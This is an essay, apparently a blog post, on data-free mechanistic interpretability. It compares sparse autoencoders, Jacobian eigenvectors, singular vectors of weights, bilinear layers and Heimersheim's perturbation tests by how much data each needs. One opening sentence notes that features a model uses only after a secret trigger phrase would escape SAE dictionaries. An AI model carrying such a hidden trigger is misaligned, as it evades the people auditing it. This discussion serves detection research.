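In the extreme case, a feature never appears in the data. Its reading is zero on every stored activation, so a dictionary entry for it can't reduce the reconstruction loss, and it increases the sparsity loss if interference from other features makes it slightly active. Using the entry for something else can therefore lower the loss. A concept that a model uses only after a secret trigger phrase would be missing from the dictionary, however much ordinary text the researchers added.

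An SAE's dictionary depends on its random starting weights as well as its training data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs that differ only in those weights. SAEs with 131,000 dictionary entries, trained on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

### SAEs on random networks

If the text supplies much of the structure, an SAE should find interpretable features even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled dictionary entry, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated that entry. In the larger models, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained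 and random networks. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

One explanation they suggest is that text is already sparse, because any particular word is rare, and a random network largely preserves this sparsity. An entry that responds to one word is easy to describe, so it scores well.

In random networks, most SAE features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. So the SAEs probably did capture something the trained models had learned, but the score couldn't detect it. Activation plateaus do better on this control. Janiak and colleagues found that they largely disappear in models with random weights.

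### Why a Jacobian needs an input

For a linear map y = Wx, the Jacobian is W everywhere, so the weights alone determine the stiff directions. In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian changes from point to point. For example, f(a, b) = ab has gradient (b, a), so at (1, 0) only changes in b affect the output to first order, while at (0, 1) only changes in a do. At (0, 0), the gradient is zero, so neither does. In a transformer, attention makes the response depend on the activations at other positions too, so the "point" has to be a whole prompt.

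We could try to avoid choosing a prompt by using an artificial activation. The zero vector is a bad choice because normalisation layers divide a vector by its size. The derivative of this operation is inversely proportional to the size, so when the vector is a hundredth of its usual size, the layer magnifies small steps 100 times as much as usual.

One real prompt is a better starting point than a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and it needs less data. The random vector has a realistic size, but we need data to estimate the mean and covariance. It also lacks the plateau that surrounds a real activation, so a Jacobian computed there would describe the model's behavior in a state it doesn't normally reach.

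### Ranking the methods by their inputs

The table covers only the data that each method uses to find its directions:

| Inputs besides the weights | Methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Singular vectors of weight matrices, eigenvectors of bilinear layers | They describe one matrix or layer at a time |
| One prompt | Eigenvectors of G or JᵀJ, the detached Jacobian, MELBO | The directions may not carry over to other prompts |
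| A few prompts | Deep causal transcoding | The choice of prompts limits which behaviours can appear |
| A corpus without labels | The Jacobian lens, the average of JᵀJ, the Local Interaction Basis, SAEs | Rare features have little influence |
| Labelled examples | Contrastive directions, linear probes | Someone has to know the concept already |

The rows are ordered more by how much the researcher has to know in advance than by how much text the method needs. *Finding features in transformers* used only thirty pairs of prompts for each contrastive direction, but somebody first had to decide that English and Mandarin were worth comparing. Even within the corpus row, the SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained used about 3,000 times as many tokens as the Jacobian lens.

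A single prompt can also provide a lot of guidance. Two of Mack and Turner's prompts, a request that the model refuses and an arithmetic problem, suggested some of the behaviours they found. A more generic prompt would test the data-free claim better. A one-prompt method also belongs in the corpus row if it measures distance with the covariance of the activations.

### What weights alone can show

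A single weight matrix is a linear map, so we can compute its singular vectors without any input data. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* treats each pair of singular vectors in a feed-forward block's matrices as a detector that responds to a pattern and an effector that writes a result. In GPT-2 models, this approach identified the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an extra network.

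Some of the most readable results come from CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) studied its attention heads, which move information between positions. For each head in the last four layers, they took the matrix that determines what information the head moves and computed its 64 singular vectors. They then projected each vector into the shared space and described it as a weighted sum of a few phrases. One vector's phrases included "pink red" and "scarlet reds", and another's included "late december" and "winterwear". Strengthening or weakening individual vectors improved the model's performance on some tasks without retraining.

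Finding the vectors takes no data, but interpreting them does, because the phrases that describe them come from a fixed list. The procedure favours phrases that resemble the ones it has already chosen, so the descriptions may be more coherent than the vectors themselves.

A matrix's leading singular vectors also aren't necessarily the directions it uses most on real text. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) measured the share of a matrix's output in Gemma-2-2B, in squared length, that lies along each direction, and subtracted the share along a random direction. For the output matrix of the feed-forward block at layer 12, the whole matrix's singular vectors averaged 1.5%. Cutting the matrix into blocks of columns and using each block's singular vectors raised this to 12%. Real inputs are not equally common in every direction. If they were, the whole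 matrix's leading singular vectors would matter most.

Directions from the raw weights failed the tests for two of the seven kinds of matrix in each layer, so Manvi and Tajreen had to add statistics from text, such as the average setting of the gates in the feed-forward block. The size of a singular value isn't a reliable guide to its importance. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares trained weight matrices with random ones and finds signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest.

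### Bilinear layers

We can get further with weights alone if we change the architecture. A bilinear layer computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and has no ReLU or similar function. Each output is a quadratic function xᵀQx, where the symmetric matrix Q depends only on the weights. The Jacobian still changes with x, but the matrix of second derivatives is 2Q everywhere, so we can compute its eigenvectors without choosing an input.

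Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits. The leading eigenvectors for the digit 5 matched its top and bottom strokes. The top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 across training runs. In another test, the network's task was to label images by their similarity to a hidden target image. One large eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector revealed the target.

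In a small language model, Pearce and colleagues studied a feature that favours positive words when a negation such as "not" coincides with an expectation of negative words. If a is the reading for negation and b is the reading for negative words, the simplest function that needs both is their product:

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

If the two directions are at right angles, the eigenvectors point along their sum and difference, with equal and opposite eigenvalues. The real spectrum is similar, with two outliers at 0.62 and −0.66. The eigenvectors therefore describe the computation well, but each one mixes the two features that the layer combines.

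To compute Q, we also have to choose an output direction. In the digit classifiers, there is one for each digit. In the language models, Pearce and colleagues took the output directions from SAEs, so the method still depends on the data used to train the SAEs.

Methods that work with weights can still need data. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* describes a method that splits weight matrices into simple pieces and learns which of them it can remove on each input without changing the output. The method recovered all five known directions in a toy network with a two-dimensional hidden layer, which no set of eigenvectors could do. But it needs many inputs to learn when each piece matters.

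### Text that the model writes itself

A model can also generate its own inputs. Sampling text takes only the weights and a starting token, and it produces activations that the model reaches in use. This could help with Apollo Research's first example, because a model that generates pairs of numbers but has never learned that x and y are related won't produce pairs that lie on the curve. Text sampled from a language model should likewise lack the patterns that the model failed to learn from its training text.

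Patterns the model learned would remain, including in layers that don't use them. Rare features would also stay rare. A feature active on one token in a million has only about a 12% chance of appearing in a sample of 128,000 tokens.

A chatbot's own text also leaves out much of what it receives as input. Users send it many harmful requests and spelling mistakes, but it generates few of either. Kissane and colleagues found that an SAE trained only on users' instructions reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web SAE. For that direction, users' text may be more useful than text the model would generate.

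### Heimersheim's case for perturbation

Stefan Heimersheim argues that interpretability should look for the units a model computes with, and that the model's responses to perturbations are a promising way to find them. The test checks whether the model responds differently to one direction than to others. This is a property of the model, so the test needs only enough text to provide realistic starting points. Heimersheim sees the exponents above 2 for contrastive and SAE directions as a proof of concept. He also regards perturbation as a shortcut, because it may be easier to list the features active at a given moment than to understand the circuits behind them.

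So far, these methods need little data to test candidate features but more to find them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used 10,000 samples of web text to choose their SAE features and labelled prompts to compute their contrastive directions. Among the candidate features, only the MELBO directions came from the model's responses, and they had the lowest average exponent.

The basins that Finlayson and colleagues found give the idea some newer support. When the researchers adjusted the steering strength so that activations crossed from one language's basin into another's, words in the target language became significantly more likely than they did with a fixed strength. This suggests that the boundaries between basins affect the model's behaviour, although the researchers again chose the concepts in advance.

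One critic expects perturbation, like most interpretability methods, to give useful information about a model without matching its true features one to one. Heimersheim suspects that true features have higher exponents than the directions tested so far. That would answer the objection, but it's hard to check without knowing what the true features are.

The same critic doubts that true features have to be in activation space, and cites an argument from Apollo Research. Another commenter replied that a nearly data-free method could avoid the first three examples, but was unsure about the fourth. Heimersheim agreed that the argument is mostly against relying on a dataset.

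I think this reply works for colours and shapes. If later layers separately ignore small readings of colour and small readings of shape, then "red square" is a mixture of two features, and the mixture test should detect that. The doubt about the fourth example is also reasonable. A gradient is enough when the layer computes only x², but Apollo Research's full version has 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions and write the results to 10,000 dimensions. Later layers can respond to at most 10,000 independent combinations of the neurons, so the 80,000 useful directions must overlap, and eigenvectors can't separate them.

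The reply doesn't help if a unit is spread over several layers or positions, because no single direction at one layer would match it, however little data we used.

The critic also warned that a trained network may contain leftovers from earlier in training, and would prefer to study how the network's structure develops. Heimersheim considers both approaches worth trying and doesn't know how much of a problem the leftovers will be.

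Other researchers instead train models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Many of the neurons and residual-stream coordinates in the resulting circuits correspond to natural concepts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to automated tests of single weights.

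Heimersheim supports this work, partly because a fully understood language model would provide known features for testing other methods. But sparser weights make a model less capable, and Gao and colleagues still find it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their results on explaining existing dense models are preliminary, so perturbation tests remain useful for those models.

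### Finding, interpreting and validating

Goodfire divides the work of reverse-engineering a network into splitting it into parts, describing the parts, and testing the descriptions. A method can be data-free in one of these steps and depend on data in the others:

| Method | Finding directions | Interpreting them | Validating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Millions of stored activations | Text that activates each entry | Interventions on new text |
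| Singular vectors in CLIP | Weights | A list of phrases | Tests on image tasks |
| MELBO | One prompt | The model's answers | New questions |
| Contrastive directions | Labelled pairs of prompts | The labels | New prompts |

The argument for avoiding data is strongest for finding directions, because the wrong dataset can hide a feature or suggest one that the model doesn't use. Validating a direction on a poor dataset may miss a mistake, but someone can catch it later by testing the same direction on other text.

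Some interpretation is possible without a dataset. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes SAE features by their connections to the model's components, then removes features to check the predicted effects. The SAE itself was still trained on data. A simpler method compares a feature with the token embeddings to work out which words activate it. This had worked reasonably well for GPT-2, but *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that it is not enough on its own.

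Every method also faces a limit that one commenter on Apollo Research's argument described. We can know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. A language model's vocabulary provides some of this information, and the Jacobian lens takes its labels from there. A stiff direction at an early layer has no such label, so someone has to run the model on text to find out what the direction means.
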